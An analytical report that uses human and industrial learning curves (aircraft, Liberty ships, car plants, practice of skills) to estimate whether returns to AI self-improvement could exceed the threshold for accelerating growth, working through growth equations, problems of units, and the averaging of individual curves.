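# Human learning curves as evidence about returns to AI self-improvement

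## What a return to self-improvement is, and what a learning curve measures

A learning curve relates how well a task goes to how much effort people have already spent on it. Engineers draw such curves for factories, psychologists for individuals practising a skill, and education researchers for pupils. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help produce better ones still. Both subjects concern how much improvement a given amount of effort produces, and how that amount changes as effort accumulates. We have a long record of this for people and organisations but only a short one for AI, so this report asks whether the human record can inform the study of AI.

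A pianist who practises a difficult passage, a factory that builds aircraft, and an AI project that uses its current model to help train the next one all turn effort into improvement. In each case, one can plot the improvement against the effort. The factory's thousandth aircraft takes far fewer hours to build than its first, but it does not help to build the next. A better AI model, however, can do more of the research that leads to its successor, so the improvement also adds to the effort.

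The question goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His argument leaves out a premise it needs, which is that the gains don't keep slowing down. Each machine might design a better successor, but each improvement might take longer than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if self-improvement runs short of some other input.

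*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls the return to self-improvement "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron goes on to produce. As the operators drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, the neutron level rose and then flattened each time. When k reached 1.0006, the level instead doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky uses the reactor as a simple example of a process that feeds itself, where a small difference in one number determines whether growth levels off or runs away. He says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds.

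Writers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. In a note for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill found that some people apply the term to any feedback, others only to feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, and others only to research that runs without humans. The more useful question is how strong the feedback is. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it is strong enough to produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress whose growth rate rises even when outside inputs such as people and chips stay fixed.

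### Capability, efficiency and effort

Capability is what a system can do. One measure of it is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

Efficiency is output per unit of input. For an aircraft factory, it might be aircraft per thousand hours of labour. For AI, the usual measure is algorithmic efficiency (A), the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, A doubles. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms meant that matching the text-prediction accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, took 1/700 as much training compute in 2026 as in 2019. A therefore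 rose 700-fold, doubling about every nine months.

Research effort (L) is the combined input of human researchers, AI labour and computing power for experiments at a given moment. Cumulative effort (E) is all the effort spent so far. A hundred researchers who work for two years put in 200 researcher-years. If they work for two more, E doubles but L stays the same. Depending on the field, E may be measured in units produced, practice trials or research input.

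An elasticity is the percentage change in output caused by a one-percent change in one input, with other inputs fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, one percent more input yields half a percent more output. When the elasticity is the same at every scale, output is proportional to the input raised to a fixed power. This relation is called a power law, and it plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes.

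Suppose, for illustration, that the hours needed per aircraft fall by 20 percent every time the total number built doubles. If the first aircraft took 100,000 hours, the thousandth would take about 10,800. Efficiency rises by 25 percent per doubling, because 1/0.8 is 1.25. It therefore grows as E^b, where E is cumulative effort, measured here by the number of aircraft built, and b is about 0.32, since 2^0.32 is about 1.25. A learning curve measures b, the learning exponent. Doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency if b is 1, and raises it by 41 percent if b is 0.5.

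### The research equation

Economists who study growth have a standard way of relating research effort to progress, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. With its constant of proportionality set to one, it reads:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research runs in parallel. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles monthly progress. With λ = 0.5, it increases progress by only 41 percent, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ · A^(−β). For a team of fixed size, this rate halves each time efficiency doubles if β = 1 and stays constant if β = 0.

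The ratio λ/β is the return to research, written r. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to measure these exponents, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show that r can be calculated from two growth rates. If effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, L^λ · A^(−β) has to stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. This makes r the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. A field that raises its effort by 10 percent a year and gets 5 percent more efficient each year has an r of 0.5. The calculation is exact only when both growth rates are constant, and Erdil and colleagues warn that it can mislead when λ is small.

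A learning curve contains no growth rates over time, only improvement against accumulated effort, so the two need a bridge. Take λ = 1 and let no improvement feed back into effort. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A^(β−1) puts everything about efficiency on the left and leaves only effort on the right. Adding up over time then gives

(A^β − A₀^β) / β = E

where A₀ is the starting level. Once E is large enough for the starting level to stop mattering, A grows as E^(1/β). The learning exponent b is therefore 1/β, and with λ = 1 so is r. On these assumptions **b = r**, and a curve from a factory or a practice room gives a number in the same units as an estimate from AI research.

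Two qualifications affect how to read such a number. The first concerns the starting level. If people had already put in as much effort before the record begins as they put in during it, and the analyst counts only the recorded part, then the slope at the end of the record is half the true b. Curves that ignore earlier experience therefore look too flat. The other concerns λ. A team of constant size traces a curve with b = 1/β whatever λ is, while r is λ/β. If doubling a team less than doubles its pace, the b of a steadily staffed process overstates r: a b of 0.5 with λ = 0.5 means an r of only 0.25. (When effort grows exponentially, the two agree again.)

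### When improvement supplies the effort

Now let AI do the research. The labour available is the stock of chips multiplied by the efficiency with which software turns computing into useful work, so with the chips fixed, L is proportional to A. This is the simplest model. It assumes that an advance which halves the compute for training also doubles the research labour that the same chips can supply, and the two need not move together so neatly. Putting L = A into the equation gives

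dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises with A only if λ exceeds β, which is to say only if r exceeds 1.

The table works through three cases with λ = 1, taking the first doubling of efficiency as one year's work in each.

| Return to research | Years per successive doubling, team of fixed size | Years per successive doubling, AI labour proportional to A | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
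| r = 0.5 (β = 2) | 1, 4, 16, 64 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Fizzling |
| r = 1 (β = 1) | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Exponential |
| r = 2 (β = 0.5) | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | Accelerating |

In the fizzling case, progress never stops, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The exponential case is the exact boundary between the other two. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if the equation held without limit, infinitely many doublings would occur within about three and a half years.

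The column for a fixed team shows progress slowing in every row, so someone observing only that team would correctly report diminishing returns at both r = 2 and r = 0.5. At r = 2, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much effort as the previous one. But with AI labour included, the workforce has also doubled, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. Once better systems also supply more effort, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the effort needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce, so diminishing returns per unit of effort are not enough to show that progress will slow.

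Computer chips show how far apart the two ideas can be. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. At one doubling every two years, four decades contain about twenty doublings, so the number of researchers needed rose by only about 16 percent per doubling. With λ = 1, this gives roughly β = 0.2 and r = 5, far above the threshold. Chip density still did not take off, because the loop was open. The researchers were people, and their number did not double whenever density did.

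By the same arithmetic, the illustrative aircraft factory with b = 0.32 would be well inside the fizzling regime. Each doubling of its efficiency requires about 8.6 times the effort of the last, so even if the workforce doubled each time, each doubling of efficiency would take more than four times as long as the one before. The example shows how demanding a threshold of 1 is for a process that learns at this rate, but it is not a forecast for AI.

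In this report, r always means the return to research, λ/β. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) instead uses r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. The two are easy to confuse because both equal 1 at the boundary between fizzling and accelerating, but they generally differ elsewhere. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the return to research is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5. With λ = 1 and β = 2, the return to research is 0.5 and Ord's exponent is 0, which means linear growth.

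Ord also objects to the conclusion that efficiency in the accelerating case becomes infinite at a finite date. The equation treats feedback as instantaneous, but each round of a real loop takes time, possibly months if it involves a new training run. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Efficiency can then outgrow every exponential while remaining finite at every date. This objection seems right, and it doesn't change the threshold for acceleration.

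The exponents can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits overall progress, or until the part it is good at reaches a ceiling. For example, low-level chip code that already runs at 50 percent of its possible efficiency can only double once more. An r above 1 today is therefore evidence of acceleration now, but that acceleration may not last.

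Cunningham and colleagues split the condition for acceleration in algorithmic efficiency into three factors whose product must exceed 1. The first is r, the second is the elasticity of research effort to AI capability, and the third is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. In the simplest model, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles research labour, so the last two factors multiply to exactly 1. If doubling algorithmic efficiency raised effective research effort by only 41 percent, say because experiments still had to wait for chips, the product of those two factors would be 0.5 and r would have to exceed 2. A human learning curve can provide evidence about r but not about the other two factors, because the aircraft a factory builds do not help with its engineering.

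Assuming fixed compute works in the opposite direction, because it leaves out other ways AI can speed up its own progress. Better AI can earn money that buys more chips, and it can speed up research on chips as well as on software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both channels and finds that growth becomes explosive when the feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere are enough to make growth explosive within six years. In the simplest model, an r below 1 therefore rules out acceleration through software alone, but not through these wider loops.

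### The problem of units

The identity b = r holds only if the vertical axis measures the A of the research equation, and much of the data people record about learning measures something else.

The shape of a chess engine's improvement depends on how its strength is measured. Players' strength is usually given in Elo points. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, under which the ratio of two players' strengths is the odds that one beats the other. Every 400 points multiply those odds by ten, so an engine that gains 100 points a year improves linearly on the Elo scale but exponentially, by 78 percent a year, on the scale of odds. Erdil and colleagues use a third measure, following Stockfish, an open-source engine, from 2013 to 2024 by the computing it needs to reach a given level of play. Of the three, only this last measure is an efficiency, in which a doubling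 means getting the same result from half the input, as it does in a factory.

Erdil and colleagues consider the general question of whether to use a measured series X, its logarithm or its exponential as A. They suggest the version for which exponentially growing effort eventually produces exponentially growing output. This rule is sensible for fitting one field's data but too permissive for comparing fields, because if a measure passes the test, so does its square, with an exponent twice as large. A comparison needs the same kind of output on both sides, and efficiency is the natural candidate because it also multiplies the labour when AI does the research.

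ECI points have the same problem as Elo points. The index rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, by about 4.5 points per doubling on the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use. On that scale, AI looks like a case of severely diminishing returns, close to Yudkowsky's pessimistic scenario in which an amount of work w yields only log(w) of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues instead take the exponential of the index, so that capability grows as compute to the power 6.5, which looks like wildly increasing returns for the same models. A learning exponent quoted alone therefore depends on the choice of scale, but their condition for acceleration does not, because a larger elasticity of capability to efficiency comes with a proportionally smaller elasticity of research effort to capability, and the product of the two stays the same.

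Efficiency is also an imperfect measure. Researchers usually infer it from a model of performance instead of measuring it directly, and Erdil and colleagues note that a software advance may save more compute in large applications than in small ones, or greatly reduce the compute needed to do well on a narrow benchmark while barely reducing it for a broader one. A single value of A averages over these differences. Still, hours per aircraft, seconds per practised task and compute per unit of performance can all go into the equation, at most after being inverted. A rise in a school test score must first be converted into a quantity such as the time a pupil needs to reach a fixed standard.

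## Experience curves in production

An experience curve relates a product's unit cost to its cumulative production. The American engineer Theodore Wright published the first one in 1936, for airframes. Labour, materials and overheads per aircraft all fell as output accumulated. According to Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of a later airliner, Wright's estimates led engineers to adopt the "20 percent learning curve" as a rule of thumb. Hirschmann (1964) explains in *Profit from the Learning Curve* that, under this rule, the eighth aircraft takes 80 percent as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80 percent as much as the fiftieth. A 20 percent saving therefore takes four more aircraft after the fourth, but fifty more after the fiftieth.

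As a formula, Wright's law is

c = c₁ · E^(−b)

where c is the cost of the latest unit, c₁ the cost of the first and E the number built so far. The learning exponent b is about 0.32 for Wright's 20 percent, as for the illustrative factory in the previous section. Wright himself stated the law for the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a US Air Force study from 1967. The difference hardly matters here. If the average falls as E^(−0.32), the cost of the latest aircraft soon settles at about 68 percent of the average and falls with the same exponent.

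Wright avoided calling his result a learning curve and offered three explanations for it, as Thompson notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012). The economist Kenneth Arrow later made learning central. Growth models of the time, such as Robert Solow's, assumed that technology simply improved over time, as Geanakoplos explains in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), Arrow called such trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and objected that they are "not policy variables", since governments cannot control the passage of time. He replaced time with experience, which he measured by cumulative gross investment. One of his examples was the Horndal iron works in Sweden, where output per worker-hour rose by about 2 percent a year for 15 years without new investment.

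Arrow argued that production causes improvement, so producing faster brings the improvement sooner. Wright's formula alone doesn't imply this. The Horndal ironworks doesn't clearly support it either, because its steady productivity growth of 2 percent a year is also what a trend in time would look like.

### Feedback on a fixed budget

Suppose for now that Arrow is right, and that a manufacturer spends the same amount on production every year. As units get cheaper, the money buys more of them, and building more of them lowers the cost further, so there is a feedback loop. With the constants set to one, the number of units built per year is the inverse of the unit cost:

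dE/dt = E^0.32

Dividing both sides by E^0.32 and adding up over time shows that E^0.68 grows in proportion to t. Cumulative output therefore grows as t^(1/0.68), or about t^1.47, and efficiency as about t^0.47. If the manufacturer instead built the same number of units every year, efficiency would grow as t^0.32. After a hundred times as long in production, efficiency is about 8.9 times as high with the loop and 4.4 times as high without it. Even with the loop, efficiency doesn't grow explosively, because each doubling of efficiency takes more than four times as long as the last.

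For any b below 1, the same steps give efficiency growing as t^(b/(1−b)). On a fixed budget, the threshold for acceleration is again b = 1, where unit cost halves every time cumulative output doubles. That is a learning rate of 50 percent per doubling, far above Wright's 20 percent.

### How much learning rates vary

Wright's figure does not apply to every product. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates exponents for 51 products, many of them chemicals. The exponents vary very widely, and half are above 0.6, which corresponds to a fall of about 34 percent per doubling. The yearly rates in the table are continuously compounded.

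| Product | Fall in cost per year | Growth of cumulative output per year | Learning exponent b | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines | 3.8% | 35.7% | 0.07 | 5% |
| Solar modules | 12.1% | 31.8% | 0.38 | 23% |
| DRAM memory chips | 44.6% | 63.4% | 0.68 | 38% |
| Transistors | 49.8% | 58.2% | 0.85 | 44% |
| Sodium | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.18 | 56% |
| Milk | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.59 | 83% |

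Seven of the 51 exponents exceed 1. They include those for milk and sodium but not transistors, which is a reason to doubt that an exponent above 1 here indicates a runaway regime. Cumulative production of all seven products grew by less than 6 percent a year. The exponent is the rate of improvement divided by the growth rate of cumulative output, so slow growth in output can make it large. Milk (for which the data track a measure of performance instead of cost) improved by 2 percent a year while cumulative output rose by only 0.7 percent. Dairy farming probably improved for reasons that had little to do with how much milk farmers had already sold.

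Part of the effect comes from the method. Production records rarely go back to the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues estimated the missing early output from each product's growth rate. This correction is largest for slow-growing products and raises their exponents most. They also think the classic 20 percent figure almost surely reflects a biased choice of early examples. They warn of a similar bias in their own data, which come from curves that others chose to publish.

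### Time or experience

If experience drives costs down, knowing how much a firm has produced should help to predict its costs. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using between 10 and 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies. They fitted each proposed law to the data from before a given year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law did best, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year regardless of production. The typical error grew with the forecasting horizon at about the same rate for every law, roughly 2.5 percent a year on the square-root scale that the researchers used. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws.

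A law based on each year's output, which represents economies of scale, forecast worse over short horizons, so cumulative output seems to carry some information of its own. A law that combined cumulative output with time fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The data were insufficient to separate the effects of the two variables.

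In a later test, Lafond and colleagues fitted each law to only six years of data at a time and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They gave Wright's law an advantage by using the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have. It still did only slightly better than the law based on time alone. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction and by a similar amount.

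Devendra Sahal had explained why in 1979. Suppose cost falls at a steady rate m per year and cumulative output grows at a steady rate g. Then the logarithm of cumulative output is itself a clock that advances by g every year, and replacing time with this clock turns the exponential fall in cost into a power law:

c ∝ e^(−mt) and E ∝ e^(gt), so c ∝ E^(−m/g)

The learning exponent equals m/g even if experience has no effect on cost. For solar modules, m/g is 12.1/31.8, or 0.38, which matches the direct estimate. Nagy and colleagues found that the identity held closely across the technologies they studied.

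Real output does not grow perfectly smoothly, and one might hope that its ups and downs would separate the two laws. They mostly don't, because adding up past output smooths it. By a formula that Lafond and colleagues derive, if output grows at about 10 percent a year, the yearly fluctuations in the growth of cumulative output are only about 22 percent as large as those in output itself. A good fit to an experience curve is therefore very weak evidence that experience caused the gain. (The same problem affects data on AI, where research effort and efficiency have grown together.)

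Causation can also run from cost to output, since cheaper goods sell better. A model by the economist William Nordhaus shows how badly this can mislead analysts. Suppose a product involves no learning, and its cost falls by 5 percent a year for outside reasons. Demand grows by 5 percent a year independently of price, plus 1 percent for every 1 percent fall in price. Output then grows by 10 percent a year, and an analyst who plots cost against cumulative output finds a learning exponent of 0.5, although the true exponent is zero.

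### Production in the Second World War

Separating the causes requires cases where output did not grow exponentially and demand was not driven by price. Wartime production meets both conditions. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected records of American military production, where orders depended on military needs, rose steeply and then fell. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of work per car kept falling.

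The researchers assembled three sets of data and estimated the effects of cumulative output and of a time trend together.

| Wartime data | Learning exponent b, allowing for time | Share of cost decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit: 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 0.22 | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products, early and late in the war | 0.06 | 60% |
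| Contract prices across branches of the War Department | 0.11 | 54% |

When they used levels and left out the time trend, the labour data gave an exponent of 0.33, almost exactly Wright's figure. Their preferred method, which uses month-to-month changes and allows for a time trend, gives 0.22, or a 14 percent fall per doubling. They conclude that experience and outside progress mattered about equally, and the version published in 2022 reaches the same conclusion.

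The three results vary in reliability. The labour figure holds up under most of the checks, but it comes mainly from aircraft and leaves out the cost of machinery. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears when each branch is given its own time trend, although the margin of error is wide. The researchers had to estimate each industry's prewar output and had no product-level figures for research spending. Despite these limits, the results are better evidence that experience lowers costs than even a large number of smooth peacetime curves.

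With an exponent of b = 0.22, learning alone raises efficiency in the fixed-budget loop as about t^0.28. If outside progress also lowers costs by a constant percentage every year, the loop eventually makes efficiency grow at 1/(1 − b), or about 1.28, times that rate. Growth is then exponential, but its percentage rate doesn't rise, and it would stop being exponential if the outside progress stopped.

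### Ships, cars and airliners

The most famous wartime example is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel that 16 American yards built by the thousand. Early studies found that each time a yard's total output doubled, labour per ship fell by 12 to 24 percent. The ship's design stayed the same during production, and the yards were thought to have stayed the same too. The economist Robert Lucas called these records "the best evidence I know of" on productivity gains from experience at work.

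*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) uses the archives of Calship, a shipyard in Los Angeles. Its first Liberty ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and 273 days, and its last took about 475,000 hours and 48 days. Earlier researchers had measured the yard's capital by its number of building berths, which hardly changed. But the money approved for building those berths and their supporting facilities was only about a third of the yard's eventual investment. The rest went largely on prefabrication buildings, bigger cranes and welding equipment, much of it after the first ships were under way. Cumulative output rose along with this investment, so a regression could attribute to cumulative output some of the productivity gains that came from the new buildings and equipment.

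Quality fell as well. Bonuses for fast work encouraged bad welding, more than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, and ships that took less labour were more likely to crack. Labour hours per ship therefore overstate the improvement. Thompson also estimates that perhaps half of the productivity growth reflects how inefficiently workers built the first dozen or so ships, when the yards were unfinished.

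One objection is that experience may have taught the managers which cranes to buy, in which case the investment was itself a form of learning. Thompson answers that the big investments followed sudden increases in orders. On 16 January 1942, Calship won a contract for 109 more ships, and the government approved $2.8 million of new facilities the same day. This is a persuasive explanation of when the yard invested, but less so of what it chose to buy. Thompson's 1997 paper concludes that almost nothing is left for learning to explain. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, his 2001 article is a little milder, finding that capital explained most of the improvement and that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning.

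*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) studies a car plant that had just adopted a redesigned car and a new production process. The plant's computers logged faults on nearly 200,000 cars over a year. Defects fell from about 70 per car to 20 in eight weeks, and to about 10 by the end of the year, with a learning exponent of about 0.3. The equipment stayed essentially the same, so new capital cannot explain the improvement. When the researchers added a time trend, it pointed slightly towards more defects, so the improvement here seems to be associated with production rather than the passage of time.

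This 0.3 describes defects per car, not costs, so it does not confirm Wright's 0.32. A plant that halves its defects has not halved the resources it needs to build a car, so the figure cannot serve as the b of the research equation. The study is more useful for showing where the learning was stored. A second shift of new workers started seven weeks after the first. They had only watched the line for a week, but from the start they made no more defects than the experienced shift. Levitt and colleagues infer that most of the knowledge lay in the plant's equipment and organisation rather than in individual workers. They also argue that experience does not raise efficiency by itself, but gives managers an opportunity to find and fix problems.

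The gains carried over much less well to new versions of the car. When the plant introduced a second version, defects on it started high and took four weeks to fall to the level of the first. A third version still had about 16 defects per car in the last 12 weeks of the year, twice as many as the other two.

Experience can also fade. Levitt and colleagues estimate that the car plant lost between 3 and 7 percent of its accumulated experience each week, although adding this loss to the formula barely improved its fit. The more dramatic case is the Lockheed L-1011 airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, and Benkard had the labour hours for every one. Labour hours per aircraft fell in the usual way until the 112th, which took about a sixth as much labour as the first, then rose to a second peak at the 181st in 1980.

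Benkard's explanation is organisational forgetting, the loss of a firm's production experience over time. Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. It laid off workers in slumps and often could not rehire them when orders returned. Union seniority rules disrupted work further, because filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Benkard considers other causes, including a 1977 strike, and finds that they fit the timing poorly. A version with a shorter fuselage, introduced in 1978, also set the programme back, because experience with the older versions only partly applied to it.

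In steady production, forgetting is almost invisible. Benkard points out that the same data could fit 20 percent learning with no forgetting, or 25 percent learning with 5 percent forgetting. Over the long run, however, forgetting changes the result of the fixed-budget loop. If a fraction δ of experience disappears each year, the equation becomes

dE/dt = E^b − δE

With b below 1, the loss eventually catches up with the gain, and experience levels off where E^(1−b) = 1/δ. Efficiency levels off with it, rather than continuing to grow slowly as in the earlier example.

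### What an experience curve can stand for in AI

An experience curve follows a single product. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if its unit kept the same function throughout the record, and the wartime factories mostly built fixed designs. The nearest equivalent in AI is the compute or money needed for a fixed capability, such as the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, or the price of answering a given set of questions at a given accuracy. These quantities can fall as the labour needed to build an armoured car did. The inverse of the training compute needed for a fixed capability is the algorithmic efficiency in the research equation.

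Deciding what to count as effort is harder. If effort is the number of transistors made, the exponent for transistors is 0.85. In the previous section, effort was Bloom and colleagues' count of researchers, and the return for chip density was about 5. The first figure measures progress by cost and the second by density, but most of the gap arises because cumulative transistor output grew by 58 percent a year while the number of researchers grew by about 7 percent. Whether the industry is above or below the threshold of 1 therefore depends on how effort is measured.

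An exponent from a factory is evidence about the return to research only to the extent that output is a fair measure of the effort put into improvement. At the car plant it probably is, because people find faults in an assembly line by running it. But an AI company can answer a billion more questions without anyone learning much from them, and where output grows faster than research effort, a curve based on output understates the return to research. The low exponents from wartime production are good evidence against runaway growth from producing more of the same thing, but much weaker evidence about what happens when AI systems do the research.

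An experience curve starts with the first unit of a product, so it can't predict when anyone will build the first unit of something else. If an AI model can do something that no earlier model could do at any price, there is no earlier cost from which to draw a curve. Experience curves also handle rising quality poorly. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite research on Indian firms in which unit costs in research-intensive sectors tended to rise with experience, possibly because the research went into making products better rather than cheaper. Similarly, an AI company that spent more on each new model to make it more capable would appear, on a plot of cost per model, to be becoming less efficient.

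## Practice curves in individual skill and in record-setting

A practice curve plots a person's speed or accuracy at a repeated task against the number of trials so far. It shows the learning that stays with that person. At the car plant, by contrast, most of the learning lay in the equipment and the organisation, so new workers matched the experienced shift from the start. Times per trial, like hours per aircraft, fit the research equation once they are inverted, but measures of accuracy do not.

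The usual description of such curves is the power law of practice:

T = B · N^(−b)

where T is the time for the Nth trial, B the time for the first and b the learning exponent. This is Wright's law with trials in place of aircraft. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, trace it to a 1926 study by Snoddy and hold that it covers the full range of human tasks, a case they had made at length in 1981. A fuller version has two more constants:

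T = F + B · (N + N₀)^(−b)

Here F is a floor, the time that no amount of practice can remove, and N₀ is earlier experience with similar skills, counted in trials. *The Power Law of Practice in adaptive training applications* (Roessingh and Hilburn, 2000) reports that Newell and Rosenbloom's exponents lay between 0 and 1. One data set from 1963 gave 0.81, which means that doubling the number of trials cuts the time by 43 percent. These estimates come from the shorter formula, which leaves out earlier experience. That omission makes a curve look too flat, so some of the true exponents may be higher.

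Practice also creates a small feedback loop, because each trial takes less time than the last and an hour therefore contains more and more trials. Roessingh and Hilburn point out that this changes the shape of the curve when it is plotted against hours instead of trials. With no floor on trial time, speed grows as t^(b/(1−b)), by the same arithmetic as for the manufacturer on a fixed budget. With b = 0.5, speed rises in proportion to hours of practice, and with b = 0.81, roughly as the fourth power of hours. Both values of b are below the threshold of 1, which is the very top of the reported range, so growth still slows in percentage terms. Practice can therefore come much closer to the threshold than Wright's aircraft did, but these estimates don't put it above.

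Roessingh and Hilburn wanted to use the power law of practice to predict how student pilots would progress. Newell and Rosenbloom had reported that the law accounted for 90 to 100 percent of the variation in most data sets, which suggested that forecasts would be nearly perfect. But its forecasts were poor when tested in a training device for complex skills. Roessingh and Hilburn suspect that the earlier fits looked good because researchers had fitted straight lines to logarithms, which makes errors look smaller. If a trial takes 75 seconds instead of a predicted 50, the time is 50 percent longer than predicted, but the logarithms differ by only 11 percent. They also note that the law applies only where people set their own pace and the standard of accuracy stays fixed.

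### Why practice has diminishing returns

The psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman published the best-known record of very long practice in 1959. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, checked his article and doctoral thesis and found that the data came from ten women who operated cigar-making machines, although textbooks usually describe the study as one of cigar rollers. Even operators who had made more than ten million cigars were getting faster, though only very slightly. However, the women had different amounts of experience, so the curve partly compares different people. If slow operators tended to leave the job, the veterans would look faster for that reason as well.

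Crossman explained the curve as the result of workers searching for better methods by trial and error. Each trial gives a worker a chance of finding a quicker way to do the job. As her method improves, fewer methods remain that would beat it, so improvements become rarer and smaller.

Rosenbloom and Newell proposed a different mechanism, called chunking. In their example task, a person sees ten lights, some of them on, and presses the matching buttons. There are 1,023 possible combinations, and practice curves followed a power law over more than 75,000 trials. In their theory, people learn patterns of lights as single units, or chunks, and build larger chunks out of smaller ones. Handling one large chunk takes less time than handling its parts, but large patterns recur less often. A given arrangement of two lights turns up on about one trial in four, and a given arrangement of all ten only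 about once in a thousand. People in their theory acquire chunks at a steady rate, and later chunks save more time on each use but are useful far less often.

A simulation of learning by chunking produced a power law over 72,633 trials. To get this result, Rosenbloom and Newell had to assume that the program picked up a new chunk on only 1 percent of opportunities. Otherwise it would have mastered the whole task within three or four passes through the combinations. The simulation shows that chunking can produce a power law, but not that it does so in people.

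In both explanations, returns diminish because of the task, as better methods become scarcer and useful patterns rarer no matter who is learning. A tireless learner would move along such a curve faster without changing its shape.

### Averages and individuals

Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged the data from all the participants in each experiment before fitting a curve. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort objected to this in 2000. When they fitted each person's data separately, across 17 data sets, most people's curves followed an exponential more closely than a power law:

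T = F + B · e^(−kN)

Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, explain the difference in terms of the time a learner could still save. On an exponential curve, each trial removes the same fraction, k, of that time. On a power curve for a learner with no earlier experience, the Nth trial removes a fraction b/N, which shrinks with practice.

Averaging can turn exponential learning curves into a power law. Suppose three people each start a task 60 seconds slower than their eventual best. The fast learner halves the excess every 5 trials, the medium learner every 20 and the slow learner every 80, so all three curves are exactly exponential. The last column gives a power law with an exponent of 1, 60 × 18/(N + 18).

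| Trials | Fast learner | Medium learner | Slow learner | Average | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| 10 | 15 s | 42 s | 55 s | 37 s | 39 s |
| 20 | 3.8 s | 30 s | 50 s | 28 s | 28 s |
| 40 | 0.2 s | 15 s | 42 s | 19 s | 19 s |
| 80 | 0 s | 3.8 s | 30 s | 11 s | 11 s |
| 160 | 0 s | 0.2 s | 15 s | 5.1 s | 6.1 s |
| 640 | 0 s | 0 s | 0.2 s | 0.08 s | 1.6 s |

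Up to trial 80, the power law fits the average almost perfectly, although it describes none of the three people. All three contribute to the average gain early on, but later only the slow learner still has room to improve, so the average improves more and more slowly. Extrapolating the fit from the first 80 trials to trial 640 gives an excess of 1.6 seconds, about twenty times the true figure.

The two curves can differ even more for a single learner. If someone has removed half of the excess time by trial 100, only 0.1 percent of the excess remains at trial 1,000 under an exponential curve, compared with 35 percent under a power law that starts at trial 1. Under the power law, the learner can go on improving for many thousands of trials.

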